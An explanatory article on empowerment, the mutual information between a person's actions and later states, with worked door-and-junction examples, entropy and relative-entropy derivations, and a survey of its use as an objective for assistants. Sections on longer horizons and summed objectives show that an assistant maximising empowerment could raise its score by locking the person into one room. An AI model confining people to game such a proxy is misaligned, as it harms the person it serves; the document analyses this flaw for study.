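# Empowerment as Mutual Information Between Human Actions and Future States

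## What is empowerment, and what must a reader know to follow it?

Empowerment is a quantity from information theory that measures, in bits, how much knowing a person's current action reduces uncertainty about the state of the world some steps later. Researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence first used it to describe an agent's influence over its own surroundings. Since the mid-2010s, some have proposed that an assistant, such as a robot or a program, should keep empowerment high for the person it works with.

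A person stands at a junction in a corridor, with one room behind a door on the left and another behind a door on the right. An assistant can lock or open the doors, and if the person finds one locked, they turn round and use the other. An observer sees which way the person sets off and guesses which room they will end up in. With both doors open, the observer can always guess correctly. If the assistant always keeps the left-hand door locked, the person ends up in the right-hand room either way, so seeing the move doesn't help the observer guess. For a person who sets off left and right equally often, empowerment is 1 bit with both doors open and 0 bits with the left-hand door locked. The calculation doesn't take into account which room the person wants.

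### The two-party decision process

A state is a full description of the world at one moment. The junction example has three states: the person is at the junction, in the left-hand room, or in the right-hand room. The locks spring open after each step, so the state doesn't need to include them. An action is what one party does in one step. The person can set off left or right, and the assistant can leave both doors open, lock the left one, or lock the right one. A policy is a rule, possibly random, by which a party chooses an action in each state. Suppose the human policy is to set off left with probability 0.5, and the assistant policy is to leave both doors open with probability 0.8 and lock each door with probability 0.1.

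Finally, transition probabilities give the chance of each next state for every combination of current state, human action and assistant action. If the person heads left while the assistant locks the left-hand door, the next state is the right-hand room with probability 1. In the notation of *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), the human draws an action aᴴ from a policy πᴴ(aᴴ | s), the robot draws aᴿ from πᴿ(aᴿ | s), and the world moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ).

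The person and the assistant act at the same time, so the assistant cannot see the person's move before choosing its own. It also does not know the person's goal. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, give the person a goal from a finite list of candidates. The human policy can depend on this goal, while the assistant policy depends only on the state.

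To find out what the person's move does on its own, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues average the transition probabilities over the assistant's possible actions. At the junction, a person who sets off left reaches the left-hand room unless the assistant happens to lock that door, so the probability is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. The same sum for the other door gives this table:

| The person's move | Ends in the left-hand room | Ends in the right-hand room |
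|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Right | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Information theorists call such a table a channel. For each signal sent, it gives the probability of each signal that could be received. The standard example is a noisy telephone line. Here the move is the signal sent, the room is the signal received, and the assistant's unpredictable locking is the noise. The table depends on the assistant's policy but not on how often the person chooses to go left.

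### Uncertainty in bits

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, build the measure from quantities that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. The basic one is entropy, the average uncertainty about a random quantity X before anyone observes it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

An outcome of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, and entropy is the average surprise. A fair coin has two equally likely outcomes of 1 bit each, so its entropy is 1 bit. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, heads carries only 0.152 bits and tails carries 3.322 bits, so its entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero because its outcome is certain.

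At the junction, the person goes left or right with equal probability and the locks work the same way on both sides, so an observer who has not seen the move has 1 bit of uncertainty about the room, as with the fair coin. Once the observer has seen the move, one room has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1, as with the biased coin, and 0.469 bits of uncertainty remain. This remainder is the conditional entropy of the room given the move. The mutual information is the difference, 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. It measures the average fall in uncertainty about one quantity when another becomes known. Mutual information is symmetric, so seeing the room reduces uncertainty about the move by the same average amount. The number alone therefore does not establish what causes what.

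Relative entropy, also known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, describes how far one probability distribution departs from another. Before the move, the observer's forecast for the two rooms is 0.5 and 0.5; after a move to the left it is 0.9 and 0.1. The relative entropy of the later forecast with respect to the earlier one is

0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.531 bits.

Swapping the two forecasts changes the result to 0.737 bits, so relative entropy is not a distance in the everyday sense. The value 0.531 has come up twice because the average of this relative entropy over the person's moves always equals the mutual information.

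Suppose the assistant at the junction leaves both doors open permanently, and the person goes left nine times out of ten out of habit. The person's move still fully determines which room they enter, but an observer could usually have guessed it beforehand, so the mutual information is only 0.469 bits. If the person chose each side equally often, it would be 1 bit, the maximum over all ways of choosing. This maximum is the capacity of the channel. Many authors call it empowerment, and it may be termed capacity empowerment. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* introduces the term effective empowerment for the mutual information under the policies that the person and the assistant actually follow. The literature often fails to distinguish the two clearly. The person at the junction has a capacity empowerment of 1 bit and an effective empowerment of 0.469 bits, and a change of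 habit would alter only the latter.

### An agent's measure of its own control

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv originally defined empowerment as the capacity of the channel from a sequence of n actions to what the agent's sensor registers after the last one. They specified that this measures what the agent could do in principle, which generally differs from what it does. They wanted a general utility function, a rule for which situations an adaptive system should prefer, so that designers would not have to write a new one for every task. They suspected that one might exist because similar strivings recur in very different places. A chimpanzee of high status has more choice of mates, money opens up more activities to its owner, and a player of Othello does well to keep many moves available. An agent's control over the world depends on how many states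 it can reliably bring about and tell apart, so an agent that perceives the same result from a hundred different actions has no control.

Klyubin and colleagues calculate empowerment in small grid worlds. An agent on an unbounded square grid can step in four directions or stay put, and its sensor registers its position. Nothing is random, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells the agent can reach: log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits for one step, log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits for two and log₂ 61 = 5.93 bits for five. Adding a box that the agent cannot move lowers five-step empowerment to as little as 5.86 bits nearby, because the box blocks some paths. If the agent can push the box and the sensor registers the box's position, empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can also change where the box ends up. If the sensor does not register the pushable box, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere.

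The last result shows how much empowerment depends on the description of the world. Whoever picks the sensor decides which differences count as outcomes. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) still includes this choice in its definition of a single agent's empowerment, which is a channel capacity with a sensor that selects the parts of the future state that the agent seeks to control.

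Salge and colleagues explain the appeal of empowerment with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, and they decide this without working through how their lives might go. Empowerment is meant as a proxy for that kind of preparedness. An agent with any kind of body can compute it from the local effects of its actions, without reference to a task. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that, because of this generality, an agent that maximises empowerment will not seek out a state somebody wants it to reach unless that state is highly empowered.

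### The turn to the human

So far, the agent whose options are measured has also been the agent that acts. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, separated the two roles. They started from the three laws that the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov published in 1942: a robot may not injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction, must obey human orders, and must protect its own existence, with the earlier laws taking precedence. Robots cannot follow these laws as written because a term like "harm" is ambiguous even to lawyers, let alone to a machine that perceives the world differently. Salge and Polani proposed replacing each law with a capacity. The robot's own empowerment replaces self-preservation. Transfer empowerment, the capacity from the human's actions to the robot's sensors, replaces obedience, since it is high when the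 robot stays within the human's influence and responds reliably. Human empowerment, the capacity from the human's actions to the human's own later perceptions, replaces protection from harm, and the robot chooses its actions to raise this human empowerment.

One of their simulations resembles the junction with its doors. A laser beam bars a person's way, but the robot can block it with its body unharmed. Human empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because the person can then walk past. It is low when the robot stands right next to the person and obstructs them, and it doesn't vary when the robot is too far away to make a difference. The preference for blocking the beam follows from counting what the person could do, without any programmed rule about lasers.

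This was a proof of principle in simple simulations, and Salge and Polani did not present it as a complete account of ethical behaviour for robots. They said the robot would need a way to recognise the human, a model of the human's possible actions and perceptions, and a sufficiently accurate forecast of what follows from them. They regarded the time horizon as a critical limitation. Societies restrict what people may do today to prevent damage much later, for example through environmental law. A robot that looks only a few steps ahead would count the restriction as a loss and miss the benefit.

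### Help without a guess at the goal

Later work made human empowerment a training objective for assistants, with another motive: to avoid the problems of inferring what a person wants, which is the established approach to assistance. The standard formal version of that approach is the assistance game. Person and machine share a reward function (a score for how good each outcome is) that only the person knows, and the machine estimates it from the person's behaviour. The estimate can be wrong because people sometimes act against their own goals, do not always know them and change their minds. The right goal also may not be among those the machine considers. An assistant that works hard towards a wrong estimate can do real damage.

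Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, illustrate the difference with a robot that operates four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but a robot that infers goals wrongly concludes that they want B. A robot that tries to increase the person's empowerment opens both B and C. Opening A or D as well would add nothing, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C. Empowerment can also guide how a robot helps once the goal is clear. If heavy objects block a hallway, the robot can carry the person past them or clear a path. Clearing a path gives the person more empowerment, because empowerment measures what the person's own actions can achieve.

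Du and colleagues compared the two approaches on a grid where blocks hem in a simulated person who heads straight for a goal. The assistant can move the blocks but cannot see the goal. In the harder arrangement, the person starts at the centre with a block on all four sides. The results below are from 100 trials with random goals, and the average number of steps includes only the trials in which the person reached the goal.

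| What guides the assistant | Person reaches the goal | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal among them | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 55% | 3.3 |
| Goal inference, every space a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Human empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |
| Full knowledge of the goal | 100% | 1.91 |

The failures occurred when an assistant that was mistaken or unsure about the goal put a block on top of it. The person then waited in the next square and gave no further sign of where they wanted to go, so the assistant never corrected itself. An assistant guided by empowerment keeps no list of goals and did not fail this way, but it took nearly twice as many steps as goal inference with a short and correct list. The test was also limited to a simulated person who always moved greedily towards a single fixed spot. On this evidence, goal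 inference is the better choice when the possible goals are few and known, and empowerment is safer when they are many or the list may be wrong.

Empowerment leaves out the person's goal but still requires some assumptions about the person. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* states one structural requirement, that the human's actions can be identified in the environment. This is much weaker than requiring a model of what the human values or how rationally they pursue it. A designer must also choose what counts as a state and how far ahead to look.

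## How is empowerment defined over a finite horizon?

Suppose a designer has settled what counts as a state and has chosen a horizon of K steps. The empowerment of a person in state sₜ is then

I(aₜ; sₜ₊ₖ | sₜ) = E[ log₂ ( P(sₜ₊ₖ | sₜ, aₜ) / P(sₜ₊ₖ | sₜ) ) ]

Here t is the present step, aₜ is the person's action in that step, and sₜ₊ₖ is the state K steps later. The top of the fraction is the probability of that future state given the present state and the action. The bottom is its probability given only the present state. If the action made the future state more likely, the ratio is above 1 and its logarithm is positive. The logarithm is negative if the action made the state less likely, and zero if it made no difference. E is the average over all combinations of action and future state, weighted by how often each occurs. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*,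 notes that this average is never negative, even though a single logarithm can be.

The bar before sₜ on the left-hand side means the observer already knows the present state. Removing this condition produces a different quantity. Belikov describes an agent that always turns left in one room and right in another. An observer can tell from its actions which room it is in, but once the room is known, the action is certain and carries almost no information about what follows.

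### Where the two policies come in

For a horizon of one step, the top of the fraction comes from the channel table for the junction, which already averages over the assistant's possible moves. Writing a for the person's action and aᴿ for the assistant's,

P₁(s′ | s, a) = Σ πᴿ(aᴿ | s) P(s′ | s, a, aᴿ)

where the sum runs over the assistant's actions. For a longer horizon, both parties carry on as they usually would:

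Pₖ(g | s, a) = Σ P₁(s′ | s, a) πᴴ(a′ | s′) Pₖ₋₁(g | s′, a′)

Here g is the future state, and the sum runs over every next state s′ and every action a′ the person might take there. Applying the rule repeatedly extends the forecast from one step to K steps. The denominator is the average of the numerator over the actions the person might take now, Σ πᴴ(a | s) Pₖ(g | s, a).

The assistant policy therefore affects every step up to the horizon. The human policy sets how often the person chooses each action now and what they do afterwards. Only the present action counts as the signal. The person's later actions are part of the channel, along with the assistant's.

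### Two doors and three habits

For a person at the junction who picks left and right equally often and reaches the chosen room with probability 0.9, the formula gives 0.531 bits, as before. A person who picks left 90% of the time ends up in the left-hand room with probability 0.82. The observer expects a move to the left, so it contributes only 0.036 bits on average. A move to the right contributes 1.786 bits but happens one time in ten. The total is 0.9 × 0.036 + 0.1 × 1.786 = 0.211 bits, most of it from the rare move. If a person always picks left, both forecasts are identical and every logarithm is zero, so the empowerment is zero, but this does not establish whether the person lacks control.

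### What a longer horizon does

Now add a connecting door between the two rooms. At every step after the first, the person tries this door with probability 0.2, and the assistant has it unlocked with probability 0.5. The person therefore changes rooms with probability 0.1 per step. After K steps they are in the room they first chose with probability (1 + 0.8ᴷ)/2. For a person who picks evenly at the junction, the values are:

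| Horizon K | Probability of being in the chosen room | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.531 |
| 2 | 0.820 | 0.320 |
| 3 | 0.756 | 0.198 |
| 5 | 0.664 | 0.079 |
| 10 | 0.554 | 0.008 |

If both policies depend only on the current state, empowerment cannot increase with K, because the current action affects later states only through the next state. A person with a private goal can be an exception, because their first action also gives information about their later actions.

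How quickly empowerment declines depends on what both parties do later. If the assistant keeps the connecting door locked, the person stays in the first room they enter, and their empowerment at the junction is 0.531 bits at every horizon. At K = 10, the assistant can therefore raise that empowerment more than sixtyfold by confining the person to one room. This happens because the definition treats the person's later moves as noise that blurs the effect of the present one. Treating a whole sequence of actions as the signal avoids this problem, and summing empowerment over time avoids it in some cases.

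### Capacity empowerment

In symbols, the 2005 definition by Klyubin and colleagues is

C(sₜ) = max I(aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₙ₋₁; sₜ₊ₙ | sₜ)

The maximum is over all probability distributions on sequences of n actions, and sₜ₊ₙ is the final sensor reading, which is the same as the state if the sensor registers everything.

In a deterministic world, capacity is the logarithm of the number of reachable states, because the best distribution over action sequences makes those states equally likely. On the open grid, that number is 2n² + 2n + 1. It grows with the horizon because the agent chooses more actions, whereas the information a single action provides about the future state declines. Walls reduce the number of reachable states. In a walled maze of 100 cells, Klyubin and colleagues found ten-step values between 4.50 and 6.41 bits, which correspond to roughly 23 and 85 reachable cells. The values tended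 to be highest in cells with the shortest average walking distance to the others.

Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) explain in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* why they maximize mutual information over action distributions instead of assuming that the agent picks each action with equal probability. Suppose 99 of an agent's 100 actions lead to one state and the remaining action leads to another. If all actions are equally likely, the mutual information is only 0.08 bits, although the agent can choose between two distinct states. The maximum is 1 bit, because the best distribution gives the remaining action half the probability.

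Longer sequences make the problem worse. Jung and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions, and report the results as an effective number of distinguishable outcomes. In one state the two actions lead to different places, so both measures equal 2 for a single step. At five steps there are 32 sequences, and many end in a state the agent cannot leave. Picking evenly among them gives 1.14, while the maximum stays at 2.

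The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm finds the maximum by repeated adjustment. Suppose the assistant at the junction locks the left-hand door half the time and never locks the right-hand one. Looking one step ahead, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Give every action the same probability. Left and right both start at 0.5, so the average forecast is 0.25 for the left-hand room and 0.75 for the right-hand one.
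2. For each action, compute the relative entropy of its own forecast with respect to the average forecast. This is 0.208 bits for left and 0.415 bits for right.
3. Multiply each action's probability by 2 raised to its relative entropy, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Left falls to 0.464.
4. Recompute the average forecast and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the mutual information stops rising.

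The mutual information starts at 0.311 bits, rises to 0.317 after one round and settles at 0.322, when the person goes left 40% of the time. Both actions then have a relative entropy of 0.322 bits, so shifting probability between them can't increase the mutual information further.

The algorithm treats each complete action sequence as a single action, which takes a lot of computation. With five actions and ten steps there are 9,765,625 sequences, and in the version by Jung and colleagues the computation per round grows with the square of that number. They mostly used horizons of three or five steps.

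According to Belikov, capacity depends on the state, the dynamics of the environment and the available actions, but not on the agent's policy. If there is an assistant, its policy is part of the dynamics. With each door locked one time in ten, the junction has a capacity of 0.531 bits for all three habits. Effective empowerment also depends on the agent's policy, which is why it came to 0.531, 0.211 and 0 bits for the three habits. It cannot exceed capacity, provided both calculations use the same signal, outcome and horizon and allow the same kinds of plan.

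Each measure has a drawback for an assistant. Capacity counts options that the person may never use, and effective empowerment falls when the person merely settles into a habit. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* favours the effective version, partly for the practical reason that an assistant sees only samples of what people do, not what a more capable policy would achieve.

### Plans that react

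A sequence of actions fixed in advance poorly describes someone who can see where they are going. Suppose the person at the junction with the connecting door chooses both actions over a horizon of two steps. If they must choose both beforehand, the best they can do is pick a room and stay there, which gives a capacity of 0.531 bits. If they can see which room they are in before choosing the second action, they can stay if it is the one they wanted and try the connecting door if it is not. They then finish in the room they wanted with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and the capacity is 0.714 bits.

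Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, show how much empowerment can depend on whether plans are fixed in advance or react to events. Their simulated agent stands on the left of a narrow bridge over water, with a large open area on the far side. Wind sometimes pushes it sideways, and if it falls in, it permanently loses its influence. When plans are fixed in advance, many action sequences end in the water, so empowerment dips towards the middle of the bridge. An agent that always moves to a neighbouring cell with higher empowerment then never crosses. When plans can react to the wind, empowerment rises steadily across the bridge. The two versions agree when there is no wind, and the gap widens as the wind gets stronger.

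Tiomkin and colleagues' definition measures the information that the actions and the states observed along the way jointly give about the final state, so it also counts the effects of chance. At the junction, its value for two steps is a full bit, because if the person never uses the connecting door, the first room they enter reveals the last one with certainty, even though a locked door put them there one time in ten. They acknowledge that noise contributes to the value, but keep this form because a variant of the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm can compute it.

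Directed information deals with feedback differently. Consider a person who takes an umbrella whenever it rains. Their actions and the weather share a great deal of mutual information, although umbrellas do not affect the weather. Directed information counts only what flows from actions to later states:

I(A → S) = Σ I(a₁, …, aₜ; sₜ | s₀, …, sₜ₋₁)

The sum has one term for each step of the window. Each term measures how much the person's actions so far improve a forecast of the new state for an observer who already knows all the earlier states. For the umbrella, every term is zero because it adds no information about the new weather beyond what the earlier weather provides.

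According to *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026), Capdepuy introduced this quantity to the study of empowerment in 2011, as the directed information from an agent's actions to its later observations. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) generalises it so that actions and observations can come from different time intervals, and presents existing notions of empowerment as special cases.

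Ruiz-Serra and colleagues hold the assistant's policy fixed and maximise directed information over every policy that can depend on the past. Their outcome is the trajectory, the complete series of states in the window. At the junction, the first step can contribute up to 0.531 bits and using the connecting door well can add up to 0.322, for a total of 0.853. A person who picks evenly and then tries the connecting door one time in five generates 0.800 bits. The maximum is never smaller than the capacity for plans fixed in advance or for the final state alone, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call it the most generous measure of the influence a situation allows. For the same reason, it counts differences along the way that may not show in the final state.

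### One name for several quantities

The choice between endpoint and trajectory also matters when the signal is a single action. In the table of horizons, the endpoint value fell from 0.531 to 0.008 bits as the horizon grew. An observer who saw the whole trajectory would get 0.531 bits at every horizon, because they would see the first room, and the later rooms would add no information about the action.

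Some researchers make the horizon random. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, K follows a geometric distribution. After each step the count stops with probability 1 − γ, where γ is between 0 and 1, so K equals k with probability (1 − γ)γᵏ⁻¹ and averages 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 the average horizon is ten steps, but over a quarter of the draws are three steps or fewer. The person who picks evenly at the junction then scores 0.060 bits, compared with 0.008 bits for a fixed horizon of ten. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) draws future states the same way for its comparison methods. Most of these methods estimate what the paper calls action empowerment, the mutual information between the future state and the action taken under the policy that produced the data.

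*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) replaces the action with a skill, a complete reactive policy that the agent selects at the outset. In this paper, potential empowerment is the maximum over all sets of skills, and effective empowerment is the value that one particular set achieves when the agent picks each skill equally often. The paper traces the distinction to Capdepuy, who called the second quantity actualized empowerment. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* also uses the term effective empowerment, but its signal is a single action, and the person chooses each action with their usual frequency.

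That single-action version is now common in work on assistants and language models. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) uses the term effective empowerment in the same sense. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies it to writing, where the action is the person's next addition to a text. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) measures the influence of the language model's own actions. Capacity over fixed sequences is also still used. *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) keeps a fixed horizon and a maximum over policies. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) relates an n-step sequence to the observation that follows it.

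| Signal | Outcome | Behaviour | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current action | Next state | Policy followed, with the maximum as an upper limit | Belikov |
| Current action | State after a random number of steps | Policies followed | *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*; comparison methods in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* |
| Current action | Future or successor state | Policy followed | *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*; *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* |
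| Action sequence fixed in advance | State or observation after the last action | Maximum | Klyubin and colleagues; Jung and colleagues |
| Reactive plan, together with the states observed on the way | Final state | Maximum | Tiomkin and colleagues |
| Actions that can react to the past | Whole trajectory | Maximum | Ruiz-Serra and colleagues |
| Skill | State after a random number of steps | Maximum (potential), or a given set of skills used equally often (effective) | Ji and colleagues |

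Values in bits can be compared only when they come from the same row and the same horizon. Over two steps, the junction with its connecting door gives 0.320, 0.531 or 0.800 bits, depending on the row, for a person who chooses uniformly at random. The maximum over all ways of choosing ranges from 0.531 to 1 bit.

### From a score to an objective

All of these quantities describe one state, or one window that starts from it. An assistant that acts for a long time also needs a way to trade empowerment now against empowerment later. Jung and colleagues let their agent act greedily: at each step it moves towards the neighbouring state with the highest value. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* adds up the values instead:

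E(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σ γᵗ I(aₜ; sₜ₊ₖ | sₜ) ]

The sum runs over all steps from t = 0 onwards, and the outer average is over the states the two parties pass through. The factor γᵗ gives later steps less weight, so with γ = 0.9, a bit of empowerment ten steps from now counts as 0.35 bits. The same γ sets the random horizon K, so raising it to make the assistant plan further ahead also means measuring each action's influence on a state that is, on average, more distant. The total combines information about many outcomes, so it can exceed the logarithm of the number of states.

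This has the form of a standard reinforcement learning problem, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize its reward over time. Belikov uses the single logarithm for each observed step as the reward, since its average is the mutual information. Unlike with an ordinary reward, when the assistant changes its policy, it changes how much each state is worth as well as which states the person visits.

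Ji and colleagues build a similar sum from potential empowerment, but it produces different behaviour. In their example of a hiker on a mountain, a policy that accumulates potential empowerment climbs to the peak and stays there, because every trail is available from the top. A set of skills with high effective empowerment instead goes down the mountain by different trails.

The sum can correct the fault seen with the connecting door, depending on the horizon. Suppose a person picks evenly at the junction and then tries the connecting door one time in five, with a discount of γ = 0.9. If each action is measured only against the next state and the door is unlocked half the time, every later step adds 0.269 bits before discounting. The total is 2.95 bits, compared with 0.53 bits if the assistant keeps the door locked, so the assistant does better to leave it unlocked.

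If the horizon is random with the same γ, as in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, the order reverses. The total is 0.20 bits with the door unlocked half the time and 0.53 bits with it locked, so an assistant that maximised the total would lock the person in. The person wanders so much that one trip through the connecting door is little help in predicting where they will be ten steps later, whereas the effect of their first choice lasts indefinitely if the door is locked.

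## Why does it equal a fall in entropy, and what does relative entropy add?

The definition of empowerment can be rearranged into a difference between two entropies or an average of relative entropies. Both forms show how empowerment depends on prediction.

### Two derivations from the log ratio

Written out as a sum over every action a and every future state g, the empowerment of a person in state s is

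I = Σ πᴴ(a | s) Pₖ(g | s, a) log₂ ( Pₖ(g | s, a) / Pₖ(g | s) )

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the sum splits in two:

I = Σ πᴴ(a | s) Pₖ(g | s, a) log₂ Pₖ(g | s, a) − Σ πᴴ(a | s) Pₖ(g | s, a) log₂ Pₖ(g | s)

The first sum is minus the conditional entropy of the future state given the present state and the action. In the second sum, the logarithm does not depend on the action, so the weights can be added up over the actions first. They come to Pₖ(g | s), because the forecast without the action is the average of the forecasts with it. What remains is minus the entropy of the future state given only the present state. Subtracting it gives

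I(aₜ; sₜ₊ₖ | sₜ) = H(sₜ₊ₖ | sₜ) − H(sₜ₊ₖ | sₜ, aₜ)

Belikov takes the same steps in the opposite direction, from the two entropies to the log ratio.

For the second form, keep the ratio whole and add up over the future states, one action at a time. For a single action, this sum is the relative entropy of that action's forecast with respect to the average forecast. Averaging over the person's actions gives

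I(aₜ; sₜ₊ₖ | sₜ) = Σ πᴴ(a | s) D( Pₖ(· | s, a) ‖ Pₖ(· | s) )

D stands for relative entropy, and the dot stands for the whole distribution over future states.

Relative entropy normally means the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which appears only in the second form, but some writers call the difference of entropies the relative entropy form of mutual information. A difference of entropies depends only on how uncertain the two forecasts are, while the divergence also depends on which states are likely under each. A forecast of 0.9 for the left-hand room and 0.1 for the right-hand one has the same entropy as the reverse forecast, so the difference of entropies is zero, but the relative entropy between them is 2.536 bits.

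### A forecasting contest

Suppose two forecasters know the present state, the human policy and the assistant policy, but only one sees the person's action. Each gives a probability for every possible future state. Under a scoring rule called log loss, a forecaster who gave probability q to the state that occurs loses log₂(1/q) bits. As *On Experiments* (2025) explains, a forecaster minimises their expected loss by reporting the true probabilities, and the expected loss is then the entropy. Seeing the action therefore lowers the minimum expected loss by the mutual information.

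At the junction, with each door locked one time in ten, the person who picks left 90% of the time produces four kinds of round:

| Move | Room reached | Probability | Loss without the action | Loss with the action | Gain from seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0.81 | 0.286 | 0.152 | 0.134 |
| Left | Right | 0.09 | 2.474 | 3.322 | −0.848 |
| Right | Right | 0.09 | 2.474 | 0.152 | 2.322 |
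| Right | Left | 0.01 | 0.286 | 3.322 | −3.036 |

The last column is the log ratio from the definition. The best forecaster's average loss is 0.680 bits without the action and 0.469 bits with it, so knowing the action reduces the loss by 0.211 bits. In one round out of ten, a locked door diverts the person, and the forecaster who saw the action does worse than the one who did not.

Scoring the contest by correct guesses would make the result depend on details unrelated to the action. An observer who always names the most likely room is right 82% of the time without the action and 90% with it, a gain of 8 percentage points. Suppose the description of the world also records which half of the room the person ends up in, and each half is equally likely whatever the action. The observer is then right 41% of the time without the action and 45% with it, so the gain halves even though the action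 provides as much information as before. Under log loss, both forecasters lose one extra bit and the difference stays at 0.211 bits.

*Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (2014) makes this a formal requirement. If a simpler description of the outcome keeps everything relevant to the side information (here, the action), switching to it must not increase the measured benefit of that information. With more than two possible outcomes, mutual information is the only difference in expected losses that meets this requirement, apart from the choice of unit. Extra detail in the state description therefore doesn't change the value if it is pure noise, but it can if the person's action affects it, as with the pushable box.

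The contest also assumes that the forecaster who does not see the action knows the person's habits. A forecaster who wrongly believes that the person picks evenly gives each room a probability of 0.5 and loses 1 bit on average. Seeing the action then appears to be worth 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. *Binary Deletion Channel Capacity to Within One Hundredth of a Bit* (2026) separates the two parts of such a figure. For any forecast Q that replaces the true average,

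Σ πᴴ(a | s) D( Pₖ(· | s, a) ‖ Q ) = I + D( Pₖ(· | s) ‖ Q )

In this case 0.531 = 0.211 + 0.320, where the 0.320 bits come from misjudging the person's habits. Comparing the right forecasts for each action with a wrong average forecast overstates empowerment, because the second term is never negative.

### A predictable future is not enough

A person locked in a room has a perfectly predictable future. Both forecasters have zero loss, so knowing the action removes no uncertainty and empowerment is zero. Empowerment is high only when the future is uncertain before the action is known and much less uncertain afterward.

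*Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) describes these two requirements as variability and control, and compares a light switch with a rotary dial. A working dial offers many levels of brightness. If each turn instead produces a random level, as on a wheel of fortune, the dial is less empowering than the switch, because its variety of outcomes does not give predictable control. The paper reports that children and adults are sensitive to both properties when they choose how to intervene in an unfamiliar system. For a dial with eight levels and a person who uses every setting equally often, the entropies are:

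| Situation | Entropy without the action (bits) | Entropy with the action (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked room | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dial that sets a random level | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Light switch | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Working dial | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Belikov interprets the two entropies as separate incentives for an agent that maximises the measure. The first favours states from which its policy leads to many different next states, and the second favours actions with predictable results. In a deterministic world the second entropy is always zero, so only the variety of next states counts. Belikov points out that the agent may still not explore widely, because it can remain in a small area and keep moving among the many states available there.

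Because mutual information is symmetric, empowerment cannot exceed the entropy of the person's choice, which is the observer's initial uncertainty about the action. If someone picks left 90% of the time and right otherwise, that entropy is 0.469 bits, and no assistant can raise their one-step empowerment above it while they keep choosing this way.

### How much each action contributes

Both forms give the same total but divide it differently among the actions. For the same person, a move to the left has a relative entropy of 0.036 bits and a move to the right has 1.786. In the entropy form, each move gives 0.680 − 0.469 = 0.211 bits, because both leave the observer equally uncertain about the room.

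The contributions can have opposite signs. With the assistant that locks the left-hand door half the time and never locks the right-hand one, a move to the right has a certain outcome, while a move to the left is equally likely to end in either room. If the person goes right 90% of the time, they end up in the right-hand room with probability 0.95, and an observer who hasn't seen the move has 0.286 bits of uncertainty. Learning that the person went right removes all of that uncertainty, but learning that they went left raises it to 1 bit, an increase of 0.714.

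| Left-hand door locked | Right-hand door locked | Move | How often | Relative entropy (bits) | Fall in entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 10% of the time | Left | 90% | 0.036 | 0.211 |
| 10% of the time | 10% of the time | Right | 10% | 1.786 | 0.211 |
| 50% of the time | Never | Right | 90% | 0.074 | 0.286 |
| 50% of the time | Never | Left | 10% | 1.198 | −0.714 |

With the second assistant, both columns average 0.186 bits, but the move to the left has the higher value in the relative entropy column and the lower value in the entropy column.

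In the forecasting contest, when the person makes the unusual move, a forecaster who hasn't seen it still gives the right-hand room a probability of 0.95. The person ends up in the left-hand room in half of these rounds, so this forecaster loses 2.198 bits on average. The forecaster who saw the move gives each room 0.5 and loses 1 bit. Seeing the move makes the second forecaster less certain but saves 1.198 bits, which is the relative entropy. The fall in entropy instead compares the second forecaster's loss with the first forecaster's average over all rounds, which is lower because the person went right in most of them.

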